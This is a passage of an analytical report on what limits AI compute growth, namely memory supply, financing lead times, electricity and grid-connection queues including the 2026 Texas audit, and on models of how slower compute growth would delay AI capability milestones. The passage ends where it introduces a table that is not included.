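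Estimates of how long the memory shortage will last range widely. In July, SK Hynix's chief executive said that 2027 would be the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*), and in October the company warned that the shortage could persist through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Sellers have a reason to exaggerate scarcity, but customers, who have no such reason, have signed long-term agreements for more than half of SK Hynix's capacity in 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026). Some investors, however, worry that today's expansion will produce too much memory (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*).

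Fear of a glut helps keep memory chips scarce. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost of a new memory fab at $15–20 billion and says it usually takes several years to start production, so its owner has to guess what demand will be by then. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) in one quarter of 2026, and it plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity over the whole year. It has also promised shareholders 100 trillion won, much of it from a one-off investment gain.

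Lennart Heim, a specialist in AI compute who co-founded Epoch AI, made the same point about TSMC in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* A chip factory that runs well below capacity ruins its owner, so TSMC doesn't take an AI company's word that it will need a hundred times more chips. Buyers are trying to overcome this caution by taking on the risk themselves. Some have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the ASML machines they need.

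### Epoch AI's argument about lead times

In 2025, Epoch AI combined such delays into an argument that the growth of compute will slow. Scaling up a thousandfold in one go would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what the result would earn. Investors are therefore likely to pay for perhaps a tenfold step, wait until the new models are on sale, look at the revenue and only then decide on the next step. Larger steps also have a longer lead time, the time between deciding to build something and having it in use, because they need kinds of construction that smaller steps did not. Epoch AI estimates the lead time by how much a developer has invested in compute:

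| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a fab substantially upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new cutting-edge fab built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

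The lead time rises from nothing at $30 million to between four and five years at $300 billion, a span of four tenfold increases. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is therefore one extra year for every tenfold increase. In mid-2025, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that lengthening lead times would delay this to around 2035, reducing average growth over the decade to about 1.5-fold a year.

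Long lead times slow growth when investors wait for each order to pay off before placing the next, because each wait delays all the later steps. Lead times alone need not slow growth, since a company that knows a fab takes five years can order it five years early.

Epoch AI expects a slowdown but gives several reasons it could be smaller than its main calculation suggests. Elon Musk's company xAI built its first Colossus data center, with over 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government in a hurry could pay for faster construction. Better benchmarks might let investors judge what a model will earn before it goes on sale. Epoch AI also suggests that lead times may grow by only four months per tenfold increase rather than eight, while its main calculation assumes a full year. By simple proportion,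 four months would cut the five-year delay to less than two years.

In the Anthropic deal, the delays were real, but the lenders committed the money without waiting for proof of returns. Anthropic announced its plan in November 2025, and racks had begun to arrive by August 2026. The lenders expect to have paid out about $24 billion of the $34.5 billion by summer 2027, some 20 months after the announcement. They release the money in about 16 stages, each triggered by the delivery of equipment.

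Developers' spending has also sped up since Epoch AI made its argument. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### How fast total capacity is growing

The world's supply of AI computing power has grown more slowly than the leading developers' spending. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after ChatGPT's release. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin chips when Epoch AI made the estimate. Google's chips show no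 such slowdown, and the computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

If additions to computing capacity keep growing by a steady factor, the installed total eventually grows by the same factor. The total roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's latest figure is 2.6-fold growth in a year, so the total is now growing at nearly the same rate as the additions. The computing capacity of the largest single data center has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024 by Epoch AI's measure, or about 3.3-fold a year.

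Future growth in computing capacity depends mostly on the hyperscalers' budgets. Analysts expect them to spend $777 billion in 2026, about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and roughly the same each year until 2030, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so with flat budgets the capacity added would grow only about 1.3-fold a year, half the present growth factor. This severe slowdown would arrive before most of the later forecast dates. But analysts have recently been much too cautious. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web.

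### Growing by taking a larger share

A developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's chip supply for a while if the developer takes a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total grew threefold. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of that year. With the AI divisions of Google, Meta and xAI included, the share was still probably under half. Recommendation systems, smaller AI companies and cloud customers used the rest.

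In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to buy more computing capacity from SpaceX, which now owns its rival xAI. According to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in the Colossus data centers, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. The deal included all of the first Colossus site, equivalent to some 300,000 H100s, but did not increase the world's supply of chips.

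A developer can't increase its share of the world's compute indefinitely. Its share after n years is its starting share multiplied by (its growth ÷ the world's growth)ⁿ. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If the world's total grows 2.6-fold a year instead, as in the latest measurement, they reach 80% in a little over three years, around the start of 2029. Their growth would then have to fall towards the world's rate, from about two doublings a year to 1.4. Other developers are also trying to expand their shares, so this slowdown could come sooner.

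To keep quadrupling after that, the developers would need industry capital spending to more than double every year. Starting from about $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of the world's present output. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI is greatly speeding up economic growth by then, as it does in the institute's *GATE* model. Without such a boom, progress would slow but need not stop, because total installed compute would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat, and developers can train new models with the compute they have.

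Developers also give training a growing share of their own compute. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that this could let them keep increasing the compute for training runs fivefold a year for another year or two, even if their total compute grew more slowly. Someone who extends the trend in the largest training runs therefore assumes that the developer's share of the world's chips and training's share of the developer's chips will both keep growing, which neither can do indefinitely.

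### Customers against research

Leicht predicted that popular products would take chips away from research. In early 2026 there weren't enough chips for both. In March, some of Claude's heaviest users reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic tightened limits at peak times and blocked some outside tools from using its flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, as weekly users of its coding assistant Codex reached four million. The price of renting AI chips rose by around 30%. The shortage also affected service for paying customers. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reports that Claude was available less reliably because Anthropic's server capacity lagged behind demand.

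Leicht argued that demand for compute multiplies when more people use AI more heavily. Heim adds that AI, unlike most internet services, costs more to run as use rises, so a flat monthly fee can't cover the heaviest users. A developer can raise prices, limit use or send easy questions to a smaller model, and each of these leaves more chips for research.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that it protected its research compute. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and about $2.7 billion on compute for customers, so research got about 60%. In the first half of 2026, its compute bill was $8.9 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that more than half of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Anthropic therefore spent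 over $4.4 billion on research compute in those six months, more than in all of 2025, while its customers were complaining about usage limits.

The share of OpenAI's compute used for research fell from well over half in 2024 to roughly half in 2025. But the company's total compute grew from the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Half of the 2025 total is more than twice the entire 2024 total, so research compute grew even though its share fell, as in the earlier invented example.

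Newer chips have slightly eased the competition for computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But researchers now use finished models heavily too. At OpenAI, the value of researchers' coding-agent use, at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. If that continues for long, developers will have to choose between running more agents and giving existing agents enough chips to test their ideas.

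## Electricity and grid connections

A developer can't run its chips until the data center has power. A data center that draws one gigawatt uses more electricity than the city of San Diego, which averages about 0.8 gigawatts. To get that much, the developer has to work with the local utility, which owns the wires, and usually with a grid operator, which balances supply and demand across a region. Both have to keep power reliable for existing customers while they connect the new one.

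### Getting connected

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) describes the process for connecting a data center, which is much the same on every large American grid. The developer requests a connection, specifying how much power the site will need and where. Engineers then simulate the grid at its busiest hours with the new site added. If the simulation overloads a line or a transformer (equipment that changes the voltage of electricity), they estimate the cost of an upgrade. If the developer decides to go ahead after seeing the estimate, the engineers design and price the physical connection, the two sides sign an agreement, and the utility starts building.

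Each simulation assumes that the projects ahead in the queue will be built. When a project drops out, the engineers may have to redo the studies for those behind it.

The new power plants needed to supply the electricity wait in a similar queue. The median plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. The step from request to signed agreement alone took 34.2 months. Data centers can wait about as long. Henry's *Large Load Update* describes the Texas queue for sites that need more than 75 megawatts (0.075 gigawatts). In October 2025, most of these sites were aiming to start up by the second quarter of 2028, two and a half years later, though they may take longer.

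Developers in a hurry supply their own power. When xAI opened its first Colossus data center in Memphis in 2024, it could reportedly draw only eight megawatts from the grid, so it installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on site. For Colossus 2, it added batteries and put turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), workers began clearing land in February 2025, and by June 2026 the site had 946 megawatts for its computers. That took under 16 months, less than half the time a typical power plant needed to get a signed grid connection agreement.

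A developer can also agree to use less power at peak times. Utilities build lines for a few extreme hours a year, and 42% of Texas's capacity went unused for half the time in 2024. Texas already lets power plants connect before the utility finishes upgrades if they agree to cut output when the lines are full. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT, 2026) runs this system, known as "connect and manage", and GridLab (2026) examines it as a model for data centers. A data center that shut down completely for the 100 busiest hours would lose about 1% of the year, and one with batteries or generators would lose less.

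### How much power AI sites use

The largest AI data center in November 2026 was a site in New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts of power capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The previous largest was Colossus 2. The 1,037 megawatts cover only the computing equipment, and cooling and other overheads typically add another 20–40%.

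Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The estimate rests on only six records, so the doubling time could be anywhere from 8 to 13 months. The largest site's computing capacity has grown faster, at 3.3-fold a year. Better chips explain nearly all of the difference, since the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40% a year, and 2.3 times 1.4 is 3.2.

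Growth in the power of record-setting sites may be about to slow. The three due in 2028 will have only about half the power that the trend predicts, and with planned sites included, growth falls to 1.5-fold a year from about now. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown because it counts a planned site only once construction has begun, and a company that builds as fast as xAI did could start in January 2027 and open by May 2028.

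Analysts have misjudged the power constraint before. In 2024, Epoch AI studied what might limit the growth of training runs through 2030 and concluded that power would probably run short first. It estimated that by 2030 a single campus could reach 1 to 5 gigawatts, and that a developer could gather 2 to 45 gigawatts for one training run by spreading it over several sites, with a central estimate of about 8. For the central estimate, it assumed about 30 gigawatts for AI across the United States. Epoch AI calculated that figure by using forecasts from utilities and analysts to project that all American data centers would grow from 40 gigawatts to 90, then subtracting 60 for uses other than AI.

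AI power use is now about four years ahead of that projection. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts AI data centers worldwide at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year and chips become 40% more efficient, power use will grow about 1.9-fold, to roughly 55 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The United States hosts most of this capacity, so American sites have probably already reached the level that the 2024 study projected for 2030.

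The estimate for single campuses may stay accurate for longer. If the ten-month doubling continues, the largest site will pass 5 gigawatts in autumn 2028, more than a year before the study's date. If growth drops to the 1.5-fold rate of the planned sites, the largest site will reach 5 gigawatts around spring 2030.

### Queues, prices and private power

In Texas, the queue for grid connections has grown much faster than the data centers themselves. Henry reports that demand from large sites under study rose from about 72 gigawatts to over 200 in the eleven months to October 2025. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026) put it at 410 gigawatts in April, and by June it was 474, about 90% of it for data centers. Peak demand across all of Texas has never exceeded about 85.5 gigawatts.

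Most of these projects cannot be real. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the data centers in the queue would cost about $16 trillion, roughly fifteen times what analysts expect the biggest cloud companies to spend in total in 2027. Joining a queue is cheap, so developers file requests before they have customers, or file for the same project in several places. Longer waits give developers more reason to file early and to file multiple requests, which makes the waits longer still. ERCOT designed its process for 40 to 50 projects and received 225 new requests in 2025, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*.

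Scarcity also raises prices. PJM, the largest US grid operator, runs auctions in which electricity suppliers pay power plants to be available when needed. The bill rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year. Works in Progress attributes much of the rise to PJM's slow grid-connection queue, and estimates that the bill would have been 63% lower if 30% of the renewable projects stuck in the queue had been running. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) cites university researchers who expect data centers to raise average American electricity costs by 6% to 29% by 2030. AI companies can absorb such increases, but households resent them, which is one reason local bans on data centers are spreading.

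Developers respond to the queue for grid connections by looking for power elsewhere. Works in Progress reports that 62% of data centers are considering off-grid power. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that the largest projects proposed in the first half of 2026 still plan to generate all their own electricity, and that more sites now combine their own supply with the grid's. Some developers are also looking abroad, and North America's share of newly proposed capacity fell from 80% in 2025 to 64%. Off-grid power costs more on average and is less reliable, so xAI planned to keep its first turbines only as a backup once its grid connection was ready.

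### The Texas audit

On 3 August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the grid. Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, reports that developers had to disclose who owned and financed each project, how much water it would use and how it would affect its neighbours. Developers who refused could lose access to the grid.

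The order came during a reform in which ERCOT was preparing "Batch Zero", a study of many requests together that avoids some of the restudies needed when one project drops out. The timetable already ran into April 2027. Within a day of the order, ERCOT said it would miss its 7 August deadline for telling utilities how it would classify each project (Soos, 2026, *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections*).

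The audit then grew. In mid-August, officials expected to examine 250 to 300 projects with about 200 gigawatts of demand, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). A month later, ERCOT was preparing to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*, 2026) and aimed to finish by December.

The research firm BNEF estimated that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is about $300 million per gigawatt, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. The law firm Pillsbury warned developers that financing and construction schedules would probably depend on the audit's outcome, so some projects could lose more time than BNEF's figure suggests. But the state's utility commission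 let ERCOT keep processing connection requests in the meantime.

The audit may even shorten the wait for the best-prepared projects. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that ERCOT wants to rank projects by how far along they are instead of by their place in the queue. A company with land, money and a customer would then move ahead of hundreds of speculative requests. The governor issued his order less than a year after the queue passed 200 gigawatts, which is quick for a political reaction.

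### Is power the binding constraint?

Many people in the industry think electricity is the main bottleneck for AI. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that "every data center in the future will be power-limited", and Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* describes a severe near-term supply crunch. Works in Progress also calls electricity the main bottleneck, though it argues that the country has enough and can't deliver it to the right places. Among grid operators, ERCOT forecasts that it will not have enough power to meet demand in summer 2028, and PJM could not buy all the future capacity it wanted in 2025.

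In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to run short first, but in December 2025 it argued that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. The strongest reason to agree is that electricity costs little compared with chips.

An Nvidia H100, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws up to 1.7 kilowatts. Running non-stop at that power, it uses about 14,900 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $1,500 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip costs $30,000 and lasts five years, that adds $6,000 a year. Electricity is then a fifth of the $7,500 total, and doubling its price would raise the total by only 20%.

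A chip that sits idle for three months loses $1,500 of its value, as much as a year's electricity costs. Its owner could pay double for power for a year to start three months sooner and still break even, without counting what the chip earns in those three months.

The comparison is similar for a whole site. Colossus 2 cost about $35.8 billion, or about $600 million a month over five years. A year of electricity at full power, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and with 40% added for overheads, would cost about $1.2 billion, or two months of the site's cost. This explains why xAI paid for turbines instead of waiting for a grid connection.

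The calculation omits the cost of the equipment a developer needs to generate its own electricity. In 2024 Epoch AI expected that by 2030 the infrastructure to power the chips in a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips.

A more serious objection is that a developer that pays extra to get a turbine sooner makes another buyer wait longer. Total supply grows only as fast as factories make equipment and crews install it. The most recent American power stations above 3 gigawatts took around five years to build, and Epoch AI thought that even a rapid expansion of gas or solar power would take three to five years from the decision to expand.

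So far, chips seem to have been scarcer than electricity. Developers would be cutting their chip orders if they had no power for them, but memory for AI chips is still in short supply. Rising rents for AI chips could reflect a shortage of either chips or power, because the rent also covers the power connection.

If power begins to limit the largest sites, developers can split a training run across several. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would process part of every batch of training data, and the sites would combine their results before updating the model. Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first, which suggests that splitting is less attractive. Still, the option to split means that a power limit at one site does not cap the size of a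 training run.

For forecasts that end in 2027, a power shortage therefore looks more likely to raise costs and cause a few months' delay at some sites than to cap compute. The risk is greater from 2028, when Texas expects its shortfall and the planned sites fall below the trend. If chip supply catches up with demand by then, as some memory investors fear, power could become the main limit on compute.

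## How slower compute growth would delay capabilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, published by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker in November 2025, gives the most direct estimate of how a capability forecast would change if chip factories, lenders or power companies held back the growth of compute later this decade. They conclude that the time horizon grows in proportion to compute, so if compute growth halves, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

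### Why the two growth rates move together

Their model starts from the assumption that the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A · C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is the compute used for training, and A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply the value of that compute. F can be any smooth function. A second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

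E is the compute used for experiments, λ sets how much faster discoveries come when E grows, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Economists use this equation for research in general, usually with the number of researchers as the input. Whitfill and colleagues use experimental compute instead, assuming that AI research is limited by chips, not people.

Dividing both sides by A shows that algorithms grow at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if the numerator and denominator grow equally fast, which happens when algorithms grow λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. At today's pace of compute growth, the system reaches this state within months. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that λ/β is about 0.95 for OpenAI, so algorithms improve almost as fast as experimental compute grows.

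The time horizon then grows at this rate:

growth of time horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of research compute

Research compute here covers both training and experiments, and the formula assumes that they grow at the same rate. γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8.

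From 2019 to 2025 both the horizon and research compute grew at constant rates, so in this model γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, a forecaster needs only a ratio from the past:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving the growth of a quantity that quadruples every year means it doubles every year instead. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate. If the length of tasks AI can complete grows in proportion to compute on this scale, halving compute growth turns METR's older estimate of a seven-month doubling time for task length into 14 months.

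In the model, halving compute growth also halves the horizon's growth, because researchers with fewer new chips run fewer experiments, which slows algorithmic progress too. About half of the growth in effective compute comes from better algorithms, so if they kept improving at their old pace, the horizon's growth would slow by only about a quarter.

Past data can't confirm this link, because any two quantities that grow exponentially have a constant ratio between their growth rates, whether or not one causes the other, so the causal claim rests on the two equations.

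### A check on two families of models

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model. If γ is constant, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes should form a straight line for AI models built with the same algorithms. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, since the models within each family differ greatly in size but little in method.

Whitfill and colleagues fitted one shared slope to 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute. It explained 90.6% of the variation left after they gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level (an R² of 0.906). The trend levelled off for the largest models. One likely reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text, so the largest models had too little data for their size and wasted some of their compute. The researchers therefore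 replaced each model's compute with the amount needed to reach the same training loss (a measure of prediction error) with the best balance of model size and data. This raised the R² to 0.949.

They don't consider this decisive, because it comes from only two families and some levelling off remained. The time horizons are also rough, because Whitfill and colleagues inferred Qwen's from scores on other benchmarks and measured Llama's on METR's tasks with less care than METR usually takes. Both families date from 2024, before most developers used large amounts of reinforcement learning. Above all, the check covers only the link from training compute to time horizon. It doesn't test whether algorithmic progress would slow if compute for experiments grew more slowly, which is the more disputed half of the argument.

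### From OpenAI's budget to a date

To turn the formula into dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep rising at its 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 OpenAI's compute would keep growing at the rate projected for 2029–2030. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then falls behind.

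If compute growth slows, AI that can complete one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the trend implies. AI that can complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend implies.

The delay is longer at 80% reliability because a slowdown lengthens only the doublings that remain when it begins. If growth halves, each remaining doubling takes twice as long, so the delay equals the time those doublings would have taken without the slowdown. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so in 2028 it needs more doublings to reach a month. For the same reason, longer tasks are delayed more than shorter ones, and one-week tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by only about two years.

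OpenAI's plan implies that compute growth will fall to well under half its old rate, since a milestone due soon after 2028 would come four years late. But the plan is over a year old, and a budget for 2030 is a weak guide to what a company will spend.

The main forecast also assumes that γ stays constant, so it gives a lower bound on the delay if returns are diminishing. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues treat the levelling off in their data as real and let γ shrink as compute grows. The fit improves slightly, to 0.972, and the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven, because each further gain then takes more compute than the last.

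### Can better software replace more chips?

Whitfill and colleagues make compute the only input to research, which rules out rapid progress driven by software alone. They test this assumption by adding human researchers to the equation for algorithms. They estimate that labour accounts for about two-thirds of research input at OpenAI and compute for one-third, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year. With researchers included, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

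By the same figures, if compute had been quadrupling every year and now only doubles, research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to keep the time horizon on its old trend. No company can hire that fast, but it can add research labour by running more copies of an AI model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

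AI systems that do research run on chips, so slower compute growth also limits how many of them a company can run. The formula also treats labour as a substitute for compute no matter how lopsided the mix becomes, but a thousand researchers sharing one chip would mostly wait for it. The dispute is mainly about how well one can replace the other, which nobody has measured well. Whitfill and another colleague tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

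In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, software plays a larger role and accounts for most of the progress towards AGI in most simulations. That doesn't by itself contradict Whitfill and colleagues, who credit algorithms with about half of the growth in effective compute. The two groups differ on what drives algorithmic progress. The AI Futures Project expects AI to improve at research taste, the judgement to choose promising experiments and interpret them well. Faster coding helps less and less once a company runs short of chips for experiments, but better taste gets more out of each experiment and therefore out of each chip.

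With Lifland's median settings, even better research taste isn't enough to produce runaway software progress without more compute. If taste were the only thing improving after AI had taken over all of the research, each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster and runaway progress is possible. In the rest, the doublings from taste alone get slower, and in some simulations the intelligence explosion stalls until the company obtains more chips. Lifland thinks the real chance of runaway progress is somewhat higher, partly because a company with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

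How much a compute slowdown matters also depends on when it comes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, has a simple model in which the pace of progress is the research ability of current AI models multiplied by the square root of research compute, so quadrupling compute doubles the pace. The model assumes that compute doubles every six months and that AI matching top experts in every field does research ten times as fast as an Automated Coder with the same compute. Under these assumptions, going from an Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts takes about 18 months, with the second half of the distance covered in the last three months.

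If compute in the same equations doubles only once a year, the journey takes about 22 months. With no compute growth, it takes about 31 months. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, halving compute growth would add 18 months instead of four. The estimates differ mainly because the pace in this model depends on how much compute a company has, so research continues on the chips it already owns. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, ideas keep getting harder to find, so steady progress needs growing compute. AI's rising research ability also shortens the journey, so a slowdown has less time to take effect. If that ability stayed at the Automated Coder's level, halving compute growth would add about 12 months.

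Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill, try to find out whether AI research is near the point where progress would accelerate without any growth in compute or staff. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. In past data, raising the score by one point takes about 15% more effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a 15% gain in efficiency takes about 15% more research effort. If a model that scores one point higher makes researchers at least 15% more productive, it provides that extra effort and the loop sustains itself.

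Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive, and 16 gains of 9% compound to about four. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated, which would make the true gain smaller. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the gain per point to have risen recently, so they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

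Below the threshold at which the feedback sustains itself, AI's help multiplies the effect of compute growth without replacing it. At 9% against 15%, each 1% improvement in algorithms leads to roughly another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of about 2.5%. If those strengths stay constant, halving the growth of both compute and staff still halves the growth of capabilities. So the proportional rule can hold even if AI labour is useful, as long as the feedback stays below the threshold.

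Even a loop that crosses the threshold could stall again. Cunningham and colleagues list five possible bottlenecks: human researchers, data, and the compute needed to run experiments, run AI researchers and train models. They add that some improvements have little room to continue. For example, chip code that already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed can only get twice as fast.

Another problem is that some algorithms help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that algorithms for the initial stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, a company with a fixed amount of compute could keep inventing better algorithms and gain nothing from them. But Cunningham and colleagues also note that researchers may have invented algorithms for large runs because they expected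 large runs. If they stopped getting more chips, they might turn to methods for small runs, as academic researchers already do.

One experiment suggests that AI agents still run out of ideas quickly. METR researchers had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress flattened after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding more at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents' results came from a single run, so the point at which their progress flattened is uncertain.

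### What the faster growth of 2026 implies

Whitfill and colleagues forecast no slowdown before about 2028, so events in 2026 cannot confirm or refute the delays they predict. But their proportional rule implies that the horizon should have kept doubling about every seven months while compute stayed on trend. In March, Cotra (2026) calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She had raised her forecast to 24 hours in January, and by March she already thought that was much too low. Kinniment and colleagues reported that by November the horizon had reached 27 hours and was doubling every 3.6 months.

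For compute alone to explain the faster doubling, it would have had to grow about fifteenfold a year instead of fourfold. The leading developers' compute has grown nowhere near that fast. Something else must have changed, and how much a compute slowdown would delay capabilities depends on what it was.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's investigators at Anthropic were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the doubled pace. They tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up. The speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the choice of benchmarks, and fell to 1.4-fold when they included other companies' models.

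But training compute is only part of research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more chips for experiments. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.5, while doubling both doubles it. Once he counts the extra compute, he attributes less than half of Anthropic's speed-up to AI. His argument depends on how fast Anthropic's research compute grew before and after the speed-up, and the public figures are too coarse to settle that.

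The answer also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, the policy sets a threshold that Anthropic crosses when progress becomes twice as fast as before and AI, rather than extra compute or other inputs, plausibly caused the speedup. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

Another explanation is that companies changed how they train models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures. Two separate trends fit the data best on those three, with models trained to reason at length before answering improving two to three times as fast as the others. All three measures cover programming or mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

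nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page that the pseudonymous writer opened in 2024, applies this idea to METR's findings. On the ECI, OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once. If AI labour had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training later.

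These explanations lead to different forecasts for 2028. If AI labour caused most of the speed-up, it may partly make up for slower compute growth. If new training methods caused it, the proportional rule may still hold with a steeper slope, and a compute slowdown would delay capabilities as much as Whitfill and colleagues say. The steeper slope may be temporary, as *METR Time Horizons* predicts.

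The table applies the proportional rule to both doubling times. It starts from 27 hours in November 2026, counts 167 working hours in a month and 2,000 in a year, and halves compute growth from January 2028.

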